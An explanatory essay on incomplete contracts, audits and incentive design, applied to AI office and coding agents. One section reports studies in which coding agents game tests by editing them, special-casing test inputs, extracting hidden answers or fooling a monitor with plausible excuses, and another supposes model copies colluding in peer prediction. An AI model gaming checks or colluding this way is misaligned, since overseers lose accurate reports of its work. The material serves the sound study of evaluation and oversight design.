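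Maskin replies that these results assume parties who don't mind risk. He replaces the seller's fine with a bet at even odds, in which the seller either pays the buyer a large sum *g* or receives *g* from the buyer. If *g* is large enough, the bet deters a seller who dislikes risk. The bet's average payoff is zero, so a buyer who doesn't mind risk gains nothing by triggering it. A computer can draw the result the moment the buyer presses the key to refuse, which leaves no time to renegotiate after the choice. If the two renegotiate beforehand, a large enough *g* still leaves a seller who challenged falsely worse off.

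The bet is credible only if both parties could pay *g*, which may be far more than the good is worth. Maskin presents the mechanism as a teaching device rather than a description of real contracts, and concedes that people may not be able to forecast their payoffs as well as his argument requires.

Another objection is that the example assumes the buyer and seller both know the value for certain, and each knows that the other knows. Aghion and colleagues gave each of them a very good but imperfect signal instead. Suppose the two values are equally likely, the seller's signal is wrong about 1% of the time, the buyer's is wrong about once in 10,000 times, and the buyer always reports honestly. If the seller's signal is high and the buyer reports "low", the seller should conclude that the buyer's signal was low. By their formula, the good is then worth 10 with a probability of about 99.5%, so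 the seller doesn't challenge. But a buyer who expects no challenge will report "low" whatever his signal is. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which neither side could do better by changing only its own part. Making the signals more accurate in the same proportions doesn't help, and neither does letting the parties choose partly at random.

Aghion and colleagues also found a bad equilibrium for a slightly different kind of error, where the low signal is nearly always right when the two signals disagree. In this equilibrium, the buyer always reports "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would infer that the seller had seen a low signal, conclude that the good was worth 10 and refuse the offer. The seller foresees this and accepts 10.

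Other mechanisms share this weakness. Suppose the value rises from 10 to 14. Compared with the alternatives, trading at a price of 10 now looks no worse to either party than before, yet the contract is supposed to switch to a price of 14. Aghion and colleagues prove that for any rule that switches outcomes in this way, and any mechanism with a finite number of possible reports, arbitrarily small errors can create a bad equilibrium. A Bank of England working paper, *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), objects that their proof allows too wide a range of errors, because people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does. But in the example with honest reports, the mechanism fails even though the buyer already has the better signal.

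### Buyers and sellers in a laboratory

Students in Melbourne didn't follow the theory even when they had perfect information. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) describes an experiment in which each seller chose between low effort, which cost 30 and produced a good worth 120 to the buyer, and high effort, which cost 120 and produced a good worth 260. The buyer saw the true value and reported a value between 100 and 300, in steps of 20. The price rose by 15 with each step. If the seller challenged the report, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and could buy the good for 5 more than the reported value. If the buyer accepted, the seller received the fine as well as the price. If the buyer refused, the buyer got nothing and the seller also paid a fine of 250.

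The theory predicts high effort, honest reports and no challenges, with a profit of 70 for each side. Without the mechanism, the predicted profits are 50 for the buyer and 40 for the seller. The first ten rounds went differently:

- After high effort, 54% of buyers understated the value by up to 60, and fewer than 40% told the truth.
- Sellers challenged fewer than 30% of these small lies.
- Buyers refused the offer after 64 of 79 justified challenges. When the good was worth 260 and the buyer had reported 220 or 240, they refused all 29 times.
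- Buyer and seller together earned 7 on average, compared with a predicted 140 with the mechanism and 90 without it.

Refusals undermine the rest of the mechanism. Suppose the buyer reports 240 for a good worth 260, a lie that saves him 15 on the price. If the seller challenges the report, the buyer is fined and can then either buy for 245, gaining 15, or refuse. The seller receives 495 if he buys and loses 250 if he refuses, so refusing costs the buyer 15 and the seller 745. Even a mild desire for revenge is enough to make him refuse. Sellers expected such refusals and seldom challenged, and most buyers correctly expected to get away with small lies.

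When the students could drop the mechanism for the next ten rounds, 65% of pairs did so because at least one member wanted to. Pairs that kept it earned 56 together on average, while those that dropped it earned 94. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) also reports frequent lies in a laboratory test with perfect information, as in the Melbourne experiment.

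Fehr and colleagues tried to repair the mechanism. In one variant, they lowered every price by 20, so an honest buyer had more to lose from a challenge. The share of small lies after high effort fell to 16%, but buyers still refused after 16 of 21 justified challenges. Many buyers now feared that a seller would challenge even a true report, and 38% of them overstated the value after high effort. Lowering the fine didn't help much either.

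The published version, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), includes a new mechanism that did achieve high rates of honest reporting. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) explain in the paper's *Online Appendix* that the new mechanism aims to make a seller feel wronged precisely when a challenge is justified, so that the desire to retaliate encourages honesty. They also prove that every mechanism of the original type will fail for some mix of vengeful and forgiving people, unless it sets the same price whatever the value. A designer therefore has to know something about the temperament of the people who will use the mechanism.

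### AI agents as reporters

A firm can't make this mechanism work for its office assistant just by putting the assistant in the buyer's place. The buyer's choice reveals the good's value because he wants to keep his money. The assistant has no money, and how it responds when told of a fine depends on its training and instructions. If it would make the same choice whether the good was worth 14 or 10, its choice doesn't reveal which value is correct.

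The fine could fall on the company that runs the agent, which has money to lose and can retrain or replace the agent. The company would respond to fines, but it may know no more than the court does about what the agent saw. Alternatively, a developer could train the agent to treat fines as lost points. An agent that cared only about its points might even do better than the Melbourne students, because it wouldn't give up 15 to hurt the seller. However, Maskin's remedy for renegotiation would then stop working, because an agent that maximises its average score is indifferent to an even bet, however large.

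The problem of imperfect signals is also worse for an assistant than for two merchants who inspect the same good. Suppose Alder reports a delivery, and the assistant finds no record of it in the warehouse system. Alder knows whether its lorry went out, and the warehouse system sometimes misses a delivery. An assistant that normally trusts Alder will therefore conclude that the system is wrong and accept the report. A dishonest supplier can exploit this, just as the buyer who always reports "low" does.

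Peer prediction pays each reporter according to how their report compares with someone else's, so nobody needs to learn the truth. Suppose one delivery in ten contains damaged goods, and two inspectors check each delivery separately, each judging correctly 80% of the time. An inspector who sees damage can expect the other to see it only 38% of the time, because damage is rare and many sightings are mistakes. If the firm paid 1 euro for every match, that inspector would earn more on average by reporting "fine".

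The firm can correct this by paying more for a match on the rarer answer, for example 3 euros when both report damage.

| What the inspector saw | Expected pay for reporting "damaged" | Expected pay for reporting "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 1.15 euros | 0.62 euros |
| No damage | 0.65 euros | 0.78 euros |

Each inspector now does best by telling the truth, provided that the other does too. But if both report "damaged" every time, they earn 3 euros per delivery, compared with an average of 0.88 euros for honest work. Human inspectors might have to meet to arrange this, but two copies of one model might manage it without meeting, since each can predict the other's answer from its own.

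Copies of a model are a problem even when they report honestly, because they can make the same mistakes. A second report of damage from an independent inspector raises the probability of real damage from 31% to 64%, but a second report that repeats the first copy's misreading of the same photograph leaves it at 31%. Using models from different developers should help, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Giving them different evidence, such as a photograph for one and the weight of the crate for the other, is probably more useful.

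In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each has a reason to point out the other's false statements, much as the seller has a reason to challenge a false report. This can save the judge a lot of work when, for example, a dispute is over whether a quote includes transport. One model can direct the judge to a single line in a long contract, and the judge only has to read that line. Debate helps less with clause (c), which depends on whether the crates arrived. Unless one of the models can produce evidence that the judge is able to check, the judge learns only which of them argues better, and the firm has to send somebody to look for the crates.

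### Which reports should trigger an audit

Sending somebody to look costs money, so the firm needs a rule for when to do it. Robert Townsend analysed this problem in 1979, in a theory now called costly state verification. Suppose a lender puts 68,000 euros into a project that will bring in 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 or 160,000 euros with equal probability. Only the borrower sees the result, but the lender can learn it through an audit that costs 8,000 euros.

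Without audits, the borrower would always claim the lowest result. An audit every time would work but waste money. The best rule follows from three steps:

1. Among the reports that don't trigger an audit, the payment has to be the same. Otherwise the borrower would always make whichever of these reports costs least.
2. Any report that lowers the payment must therefore trigger an audit.
3. To keep audits rare, the lender should take everything the project brought in when it falls short. The more the lender recovers from failures, the lower the fixed payment can be, and the fewer reports fall below it.

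Here the fixed payment is 80,000 euros. Three times out of four, the borrower pays it and nobody audits. One time out of four, the borrower reports 40,000 euros, and the lender takes it, pays 8,000 for the audit and keeps the remaining 32,000. The lender gets back 68,000 euros on average, and audit costs average 2,000 euros per loan instead of 8,000. This is an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy as the audit. The result assumes that neither side minds risk and that an audit always reveals the truth. It doesn't generally hold if there are several lenders, or if the borrower runs several risky projects at once.

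For clause (c), the principle is again to check the reports that benefit the person making them. This rule saves the lender three audits out of four because borrowers benefit from reporting a failure, and failures are rare. Suppliers, however, benefit from reporting a delivery, which they do on practically every invoice, so the same rule would have the firm inspect nearly everything.

The firm should audit a few ordinary invoices at random, as well as unusual ones, such as those with a surcharge or a partial shipment. If it audited only the unusual ones, it would catch honest confusion, but fraudsters would send ordinary invoices to avoid being checked.

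### How much a random audit finds

Suppose 2% of payments go out for goods that never arrived, and an auditor checks 100 payments at random. The probability that all 100 are correct is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the audit has about an 87% chance of finding at least one wrong payment. As long as the auditor selects payments at random, the calculation holds even if the errors aren't independent of each other, which matters because an AI agent may make the same mistake hundreds of times.

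| Share of payments that are wrong | Chance that an audit of 100 finds at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every wrong payment. If the auditor misses half of them, a true rate of 2% gives the same result as the row for 1%.

Auditing a sample of payments can leave most of the wrong ones undiscovered. If the firm made 10,000 payments and 200 were wrong, an audit of 100 chosen at random would find two on average and miss the other 198. Even if the audit found no wrong payments, as many as 300 of the 10,000 could plausibly still be wrong.

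If large errors matter more, the auditor can draw euros at random instead of invoices and check whichever invoice each euro belongs to. An invoice for 2,000 euros is then twenty times as likely to come up as one for 100 euros.

The auditor should draw the sample from the bank's list of payments, since the assistant could leave an entry out of its own list. The auditor should draw it after the payments, so that neither the assistant nor a supplier can tell in advance which ones will be checked, but not too long after. The auditor can still count the chairs in the warehouse a week later, but after six months the firm may have sold or moved them, and the auditor may have only the delivery record that the assistant relied on.

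### Detecting, deterring and undoing

An audit can detect a wrong payment without discouraging the next one or bringing the money back. Each of these has its own requirements.

| | Requirement | Payment without delivery, clause (c) | Leaked personal data, clause (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Evidence that still exists when the auditor looks | A stock count | A stored copy of the email |
| Deterring | Somebody who expects the audit and has something to lose | A supplier who wants more orders | The company that runs the assistant |
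| Undoing | An outcome that somebody can reverse | A refund, if the supplier still has the money | Nothing, once the recipient has read it |

Deterrence depends on both the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty. Suppose a supplier bills 1,000 euros for goods it never sent. If an audit catches it, it has to return the money and pay a penalty *F*. With an audit probability *q*, the fraud stops paying when

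*qF* > (1 − *q*) × 1,000.

If the firm audits 1% of payments, the penalty has to exceed 99,000 euros. At 10%, a penalty above 9,000 euros is enough. Losing the firm's business can serve as the penalty, so a supplier that expects to earn 20,000 euros from future orders has reason to stay honest once the firm audits about 5% of its invoices. A supplier that exists only to send one false invoice has no future orders to lose, so the firm can't deter it this way and should hold the first payment until somebody has seen the goods.

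Unlike the supplier, the assistant doesn't have to be deterred for an audit to improve its behaviour, because the firm can change its instructions or permissions in response to what the auditor finds. Some of its mistakes are also easier to trace than a person's. If the auditor discovers that the assistant treats every partial shipment as complete, the firm can search its records for partial shipments and check all of them, including those outside the sample. However, the audit's results go out of date faster. When the developer replaces the underlying model, last month's error rate no longer describes the system making the payments.

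The firm can then try to recover money from Alder by asking for a refund, deducting the amount from the next invoice or suing. If an email disclosed a customer's diagnosis, the firm can warn the customer and ask the recipient to delete the message, but it can't reverse the disclosure. So it makes sense to rely on audits for much of clause (c), at least with established suppliers, and to have a judge check emails before they are sent, even though the judge will sometimes be wrong.

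## What happens when only the checkable part of a task is specified

Audits and judges cost money, so a firm may be tempted to reduce clause (f) to the part a gate can check. A gate can check the price, which is on every quote, but the quality of a purchase shows only after months of use. The instruction "choose the supplier that is best for the firm" then becomes "choose the cheapest supplier".

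Suppose the firm needs office chairs and gets three quotes. On the day of the order, nobody knows the figures in the last two columns.

| Supplier | Price per chair | Worth of the chair over its life | Gain to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 euros | 140 euros | 50 euros |
| Birch | 70 euros | 100 euros | 30 euros |
| Cedar | 50 euros | 60 euros | 10 euros |

The price rule selects Cedar, the worst of the three. Choosing at random would do better, with an average gain of 30 euros. The rule fails here because the better chairs cost more. It would work well for electricity, which is the same from every supplier.

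Once a supplier such as Alder learns that only the price counts, it also has a reason to use thinner steel. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, cite a result by Farrell and Shapiro that a price clause can be worse than no contract, because it weakens the incentive to supply quality.

### Two tasks, one of them measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model explains how a reward for one task can damage another. In its simplest form, an agent spends *t*₁ hours on getting the price down, which the firm can measure, and *t*₂ hours on checking quality, which it can't. The firm pays a reward for each hour of the first task. The agent does some of both tasks even without a reward, as a conscientious employee would. The argument then has three steps:

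1. Nobody pays for checking, so the agent adds hours of it only until one more would be a burden.
2. Extra hours on price make checking more of a burden, so the agent does less of it. Let *k* be the hours of checking lost for each extra hour on price.
3. If one more hour on price is worth *B*₁ to the firm and one more hour of checking is worth *B*₂, the extra hour on price changes the firm's benefit by *B*₁ − *kB*₂.

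A stronger reward therefore makes the firm worse off whenever *B*₁ < *kB*₂. In the table, *k* is one half and an hour spent on price is worth 10 euros. The last two columns use different values for an hour of checking.

| Reward per hour on price | Hours on price | Hours of checking | Benefit if checking is worth 30 euros an hour | Benefit if it is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 4 | 4 | 160 euros | 100 euros |
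| 3 euros | 8 | 2 | 140 euros | 110 euros |
| 6 euros | 12 | 0 | 120 euros | 120 euros |

When checking is worth 30 euros an hour, each extra hour on price gains 10 euros but loses 15 euros' worth of checking, so any increase in the reward does harm. When checking is worth 15 euros an hour, the loss is only 7.50 euros, so a small reward helps. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best reward by Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is *B*₁ − *kB*₂, or 2.50 euros. With a higher reward, the additional hours cost the agent more than they bring in, and the firm has to cover the difference in basic pay.

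If the agent can switch attention freely between the tasks, any reward for price ends the checking altogether, because an hour of checking earns nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom penalise delays, although delays are common and easy to measure. The owner can't measure the builder's care, and a penalty for delay would lead the builder to take less. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, and their contracts often include such penalties.

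A language model has a limited number of steps for each task and needs a rule for when to stop. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that when a coding agent's work ends once its code passes a set of tests, those tests act as a reward. Far more programs pass a finite set of tests than meet the full specification.

One remedy is to separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can help to give the easily measured work to one person, with strong rewards, and the rest to another. For example, the manager could shortlist good suppliers, and the assistant could then pick the cheapest. This doesn't work when a single activity determines both the measured and the unmeasured results, as when a worker can always produce faster by taking less care.

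### An objective that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an agent that pursues an incomplete objective for as long as it can. A person values several attributes of the agent's world, but the objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. But the objective includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one path that fits these rules.

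| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The total rises at first, because revenue and engagement started low, and then falls while the objective keeps improving. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If diversity were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it a little more and use the freed resources to raise revenue.

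Their second theorem gives the condition under which the final state is bad as well as lopsided. For every level of value *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* must be compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than *u*. They prove that, under this condition, pursuing any increasing objective that omits an attribute ends in a state worth *u* or less, however low *u* is, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove the converse.

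Several of the model's conditions can fail in an office:

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent can always trade an omitted attribute for a measured one | Good chairs and prompt delivery may both come from a well-run factory |
| The omitted attribute can fall far enough | A useless chair costs the firm its price and little more, unless somebody is hurt |
| The agent pursues the objective to the limit | The assistant compares three quotes and stops |
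| The objective stays fixed | The manager rewrites the clause after a bad delivery |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the website as an example of the theorem, but the loss there is also limited, because the total never falls below 14.1 on this path. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what will happen with a single order of chairs. The third condition becomes more realistic as agents improve, because a better agent can search more suppliers and bargain for longer.

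They also analyse two remedies. In the first, the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, so any gain in the objective is a real gain, but somebody has to know which attributes those are. In the second, a person reviews the state of the world at intervals and updates the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement for a while if the agent wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. The second remedy is hard to apply to clause (f) because the person has to see the quality at each review, and the firm may have placed three more orders before the first chairs break.

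### Removing options and directing effort

"Pay at most 100 euros per chair" and "get the lowest price" are both checkable rules about price. The first is a constraint that removes options, while the second rewards a measured result and so changes how the assistant ranks all the options. The table applies to an assistant that would otherwise choose well.

| Rule | Suppliers left | Choice | Gain per chair |
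|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Alder | 50 euros |
| Pay at most 100 euros | All three | Alder | 50 euros |
| Pay at most 75 euros | Birch and Cedar | Birch | 30 euros |
| Get the lowest price | All three | Cedar | 10 euros |

A constraint makes no difference unless it rules out what the agent would have done. Such a constraint shifts harm to something nobody checks if the agent must still deliver a result and the easiest remaining way to do so is worse in that unchecked respect. The firm can most easily change the requirement to deliver, by letting the assistant report that it found no good chair for 75 euros.

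A rule written as a constraint can direct an agent's effort the way a reward does. For example, "Do not submit the code until all tests pass" only forbids an action, but an agent whose task is to submit working code will put its effort into passing the tests, as if it earned a bonus for each one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom see constraints as a substitute for rewards when an employer can't measure the main work well. The employer can ban distractions such as personal phone calls, and a complete ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. They suggest that rigid bureaucratic rules may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. For clause (f), the firm could require three quotes and forbid purchases from suppliers owned by the manager's relatives without pushing the assistant towards cheap chairs.

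### Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

Most of the evidence on AI agents comes from programming, because tests cover the checkable part of the work and researchers can examine the rest afterwards. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. "One-off" tasks had one expected answer altered, for example from 4 to 5. "Conflicting" tasks had an added test that contradicted another. Agents had instructions not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if they found such a flaw, so any agent that passed had disobeyed them.

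GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, a benchmark drawn from real software projects. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or created an object that counted as equal to any text. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer pass by editing them, but the other methods still worked.

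*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that the benchmark's altered test file is broken in 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones. Agents would find it hard to pass a test file that doesn't run, so these faults probably lowered the published rates.

The tests in these tasks are wrong, but more often tests are correct and incomplete, which is closer to a price rule for clause (f). *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature alone, and the hidden tests checked that features worked together, as the specification also required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The 90th-percentile gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 points for each tenfold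 increase in program size. In one case, an agent asked for a compiler wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which usually means exploiting flaws in how work is graded. That label is too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to combine the features and fails also produces a gap, and the weaker models had the larger gaps. But in either case, someone who relied on the visible tests would have overestimated the program.

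More precise specifications can help. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examined repairs that had passed every test in a version of SWE-bench and, for each one, looked for new tests that it would fail and the reference repair would pass. The new tests overturned 26.8% of the repairs, though some of those may have been acceptable alternatives. The loss was only 0.9 percentage points with formal specifications, compared with 17.8 with a structured but informal specification.

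A single sentence about what counts as success can also change an agent's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Among agents told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated in this way, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. The behaviour spread through shared records. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved one of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

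### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

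| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting every pass as a success gives a result more than 23 times that of the standard method. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so little data supports the higher estimates. The 11.3 hours could be too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, or too high if METR missed some cheating. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

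METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR says the wording of the instructions can affect the rate of cheating.

### Instructions and training that reduce cheating

Zhong and colleagues measured how much the wording of the instructions matters on their conflicting tasks. The loosest instructions were to pass all the tests, and the strictest were to stop if a test was flawed, explain why, and not tailor the code to it. In a separate experiment, agents could end the task by flagging it for a human.

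| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instead of loosest instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to flag the task, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

On the short problems, the stricter wording did not significantly change performance on the unaltered tasks. Being able to flag a task helped the OpenAI models because they no longer had to produce a pass, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't distinguish deliberate stops from honest failures. The results therefore show that fewer agents cheated, but not how many reported the flaw. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but also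 lowered performance on ordinary tasks.

Instructions don't always have such large effects. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and classed 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. Prompts about the validity of results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid.

Differences between models suggest that training matters too. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, though its true cheating rate could still be around 3%. Vaid thinks training may partly explain the difference from other models, but the experiments didn't compare versions of one model with different training. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, a model like this has a *k* close to zero, because it keeps doing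 the unmeasured part of the work however much the rest is rewarded.

### Measuring a quality the specification doesn't mention

To check whether a price rule is damaging quality, the firm can record something the rule leaves out, such as how many chairs break within six months. It should choose the measure before the rule takes effect and keep it out of the assistant's instructions. If 4 of 200 chairs broke under the old clause and 18 of 200 break under the new one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The chairs may also be getting rougher use, so it helps to compare the breakage with that in a department where the manager still chooses the chairs.

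The firm shouldn't treat the extra breakages as a violation by the assistant. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If a specification requires a program to read any valid file in one format, a fair hidden test can use a new file in that format but can't require a second format. Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests are fair in this sense, so a program that fails them doesn't meet its specification. The extra breakages, by contrast, show that the specification required the wrong thing.

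The firm can also check a rule for gaps before using it. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes deliberately making faulty versions of an agent, such as one that skips a security check or invents figures, and calculating the share that the visible tests catch. For clause (f), the firm could add a cheap supplier known for bad chairs to last year's quotes and see whether the new rule selects that supplier.

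Having another model read the agent's work is less dependable. In Zhong and colleagues' trials, such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 followed a wrong test and defended the result as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted that explanation.

A held-out measure works only while nobody has a reason to optimize for it. If the firm adds "fewest breakages in six months" to the clause, suppliers have a reason to build chairs that last only seven months. The firm must then find another measure or leave the choice to the manager.

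## Who decides what the specification cannot settle

Suppose the manager gives the office assistant clause (f) as it stands and tells it to order 50,000 euros' worth of office chairs. Somebody has to choose the supplier, even if nobody can ever show whether it was the best one for the firm. Residual authority is the right to decide whatever the specification leaves open. If the firm doesn't assign this authority, the assistant has it in practice, because it places the order.

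### Four ways to handle the order

The firm can forbid the order, require a person's approval, permit it only while the possible loss is small or reversible, or state the purpose and leave the rest to the assistant.

| Clause for the chairs | Main cost | When it suits | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Place no furniture orders." | The manager does all the work | Mistakes would be severe, and such orders are rare | Staff get round the ban with a company card |
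| "Order once the manager approves." | Her time, and the delay | She knows something the assistant doesn't, and gets few requests | She approves nearly everything within seconds |
| "Order a tenth first, and the rest if the chairs hold up." | A second delivery and a longer wait | Faults appear early | Chairs break after the full order has arrived |
| "Choose the supplier that will serve the firm best over ten years." | Bad choices that nobody notices | Little money is at stake, or the assistant has a good record | The reasons it gives don't match the quotes |

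*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* applies the first two to an agent that makes a mistaken purchase. The company that deployed it could have required explicit approval for each action, and the user could have refused to delegate purchasing.

Some invented figures show how the best arrangement depends on the size of the order. The assistant chooses a bad supplier one time in ten, and the manager, working alone, one time in twenty. A bad choice costs the firm 40% of the order's value. Choosing a supplier takes 600 euros' worth of the manager's time. Reviewing the assistant's choice takes 60 euros' worth and catches half of its mistakes. Ordering a tenth of the chairs as a trial adds 500 euros but exposes bad chairs before the firm buys the rest.

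| Clause | Expected cost, 50,000-euro order | Expected cost, 500-euro order |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | 1,600 euros | 610 euros |
| Require approval | 1,060 euros | 70 euros |
| Trial order first | 700 euros | 502 euros |
| State the purpose | 2,000 euros | 20 euros |

For the small order, any supervision costs more than the mistakes it prevents. Once an order reaches 3,000 euros, approval becomes cheaper than stating the purpose. A threshold like this has to apply to the total, as in clause (a), or the assistant could avoid approval by splitting the chairs into seventeen orders of just under 3,000 euros each.

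The ranking for the large order is sensitive to two of the guesses. If the trial exposes bad chairs only half the time, its expected cost rises to 1,600 euros. If the manager catches one mistake in twenty instead of one in two, approval costs 1,960 euros and is hardly better than letting the assistant decide.

### Why it matters who has the last word

Economists have studied residual authority mainly in relation to ownership. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) define the owner of an asset as the party who controls every use of it that the contract doesn't assign to somebody else. Their argument has three steps:

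1. Two parties invest in a joint project before they know exactly what it will need. The contract can't specify their investments or every later decision.
2. When an unforeseen decision comes up, they bargain over it. The party with residual authority can act without the other's agreement, so it gets better terms.
3. Both expect this, so the party with authority has more reason to invest and the other has less.

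Giving one side authority therefore weakens the other side's incentives, so it makes sense to give authority to the side whose investment matters more. Grossman and Hart apply this to insurance, where either the company or the sales agent can own the list of clients. Sales agents who own the list have more reason to look for clients who will stay.

The argument applies to the people around the office assistant but not to the assistant, which makes no investments in the hope of a better bargain. Any case for giving the assistant authority has to rest on what it knows or how much time it saves. A purchasing manager who makes the final choice, though, has a reason to visit factories and ask colleagues about their backs. If the assistant makes the choice, she may stop doing this, and the firm would no longer have someone who could judge the chairs as well.

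### When another condition is worth writing

The firm could also narrow the gap by writing more. Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, treat a contract as a set of elementary statements, each of which costs something to write. A contract can use fewer statements by being rigid, with the same obligation in all circumstances, or by leaving discretion, with the behaviour not specified at all.

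Suppose the firm places 200 orders a year. The rule "buy only from approved suppliers" costs 100 euros a year to write, test and maintain. Adding "unless none of them can deliver in time" costs another 300 euros, because somebody has to define "in time" and connect the gate to the delivery dates. Each time the rule delays an order because it lacks this exception, the firm loses 100 euros.

- With two such orders a year, the exception would save 200 euros, so the firm should keep the rigid rule.
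- With six, it would save 600 euros, so the firm should add it.
- If the assistant would lose the firm only 50 euros a year without any rule, the firm should leave the matter to its discretion.

Language models have made conditions easier to draft, but the firm still has to check that each new one means what the firm intended. When nobody can verify a condition, such as "best for the firm", more drafting doesn't help.

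### Leaving a checkable matter open on purpose

It can even be better to leave out a term that a court or gate could easily enforce. *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) shows that this can happen when another part of a party's performance is unverifiable. Leaving the term open lets the other party respond to what it sees but can't prove. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list this "strategic ambiguity" among the reasons for incomplete contracts.

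Suppose the firm plans to buy the chairs from Alder in two orders of 25,000 euros each. Before the first delivery, Alder decides once and for all whether to use thick or thin steel. After a few weeks, the manager will know which steel Alder used, but she couldn't prove it to a court. Each order costs Alder 18,000 euros to fill with good chairs and 14,000 with poor ones. A good batch is worth 35,000 euros to the firm, and a poor batch 20,000.

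| | Contract fixes both orders | Contract leaves the second order open |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's profit with thick steel | 14,000 euros | 14,000 euros |
| Alder's profit with thin steel | 22,000 euros | 11,000 euros |
| Alder's choice | Thin | Thick |
| Firm's gain | −10,000 euros | 20,000 euros |

If the second order is left open, the firm won't pay 25,000 euros for another poor batch worth 20,000, so Alder loses half its sales if it delivers thin steel. Fixing the second order would make the contract more complete, but it would also remove the firm's only way to respond to thin steel.

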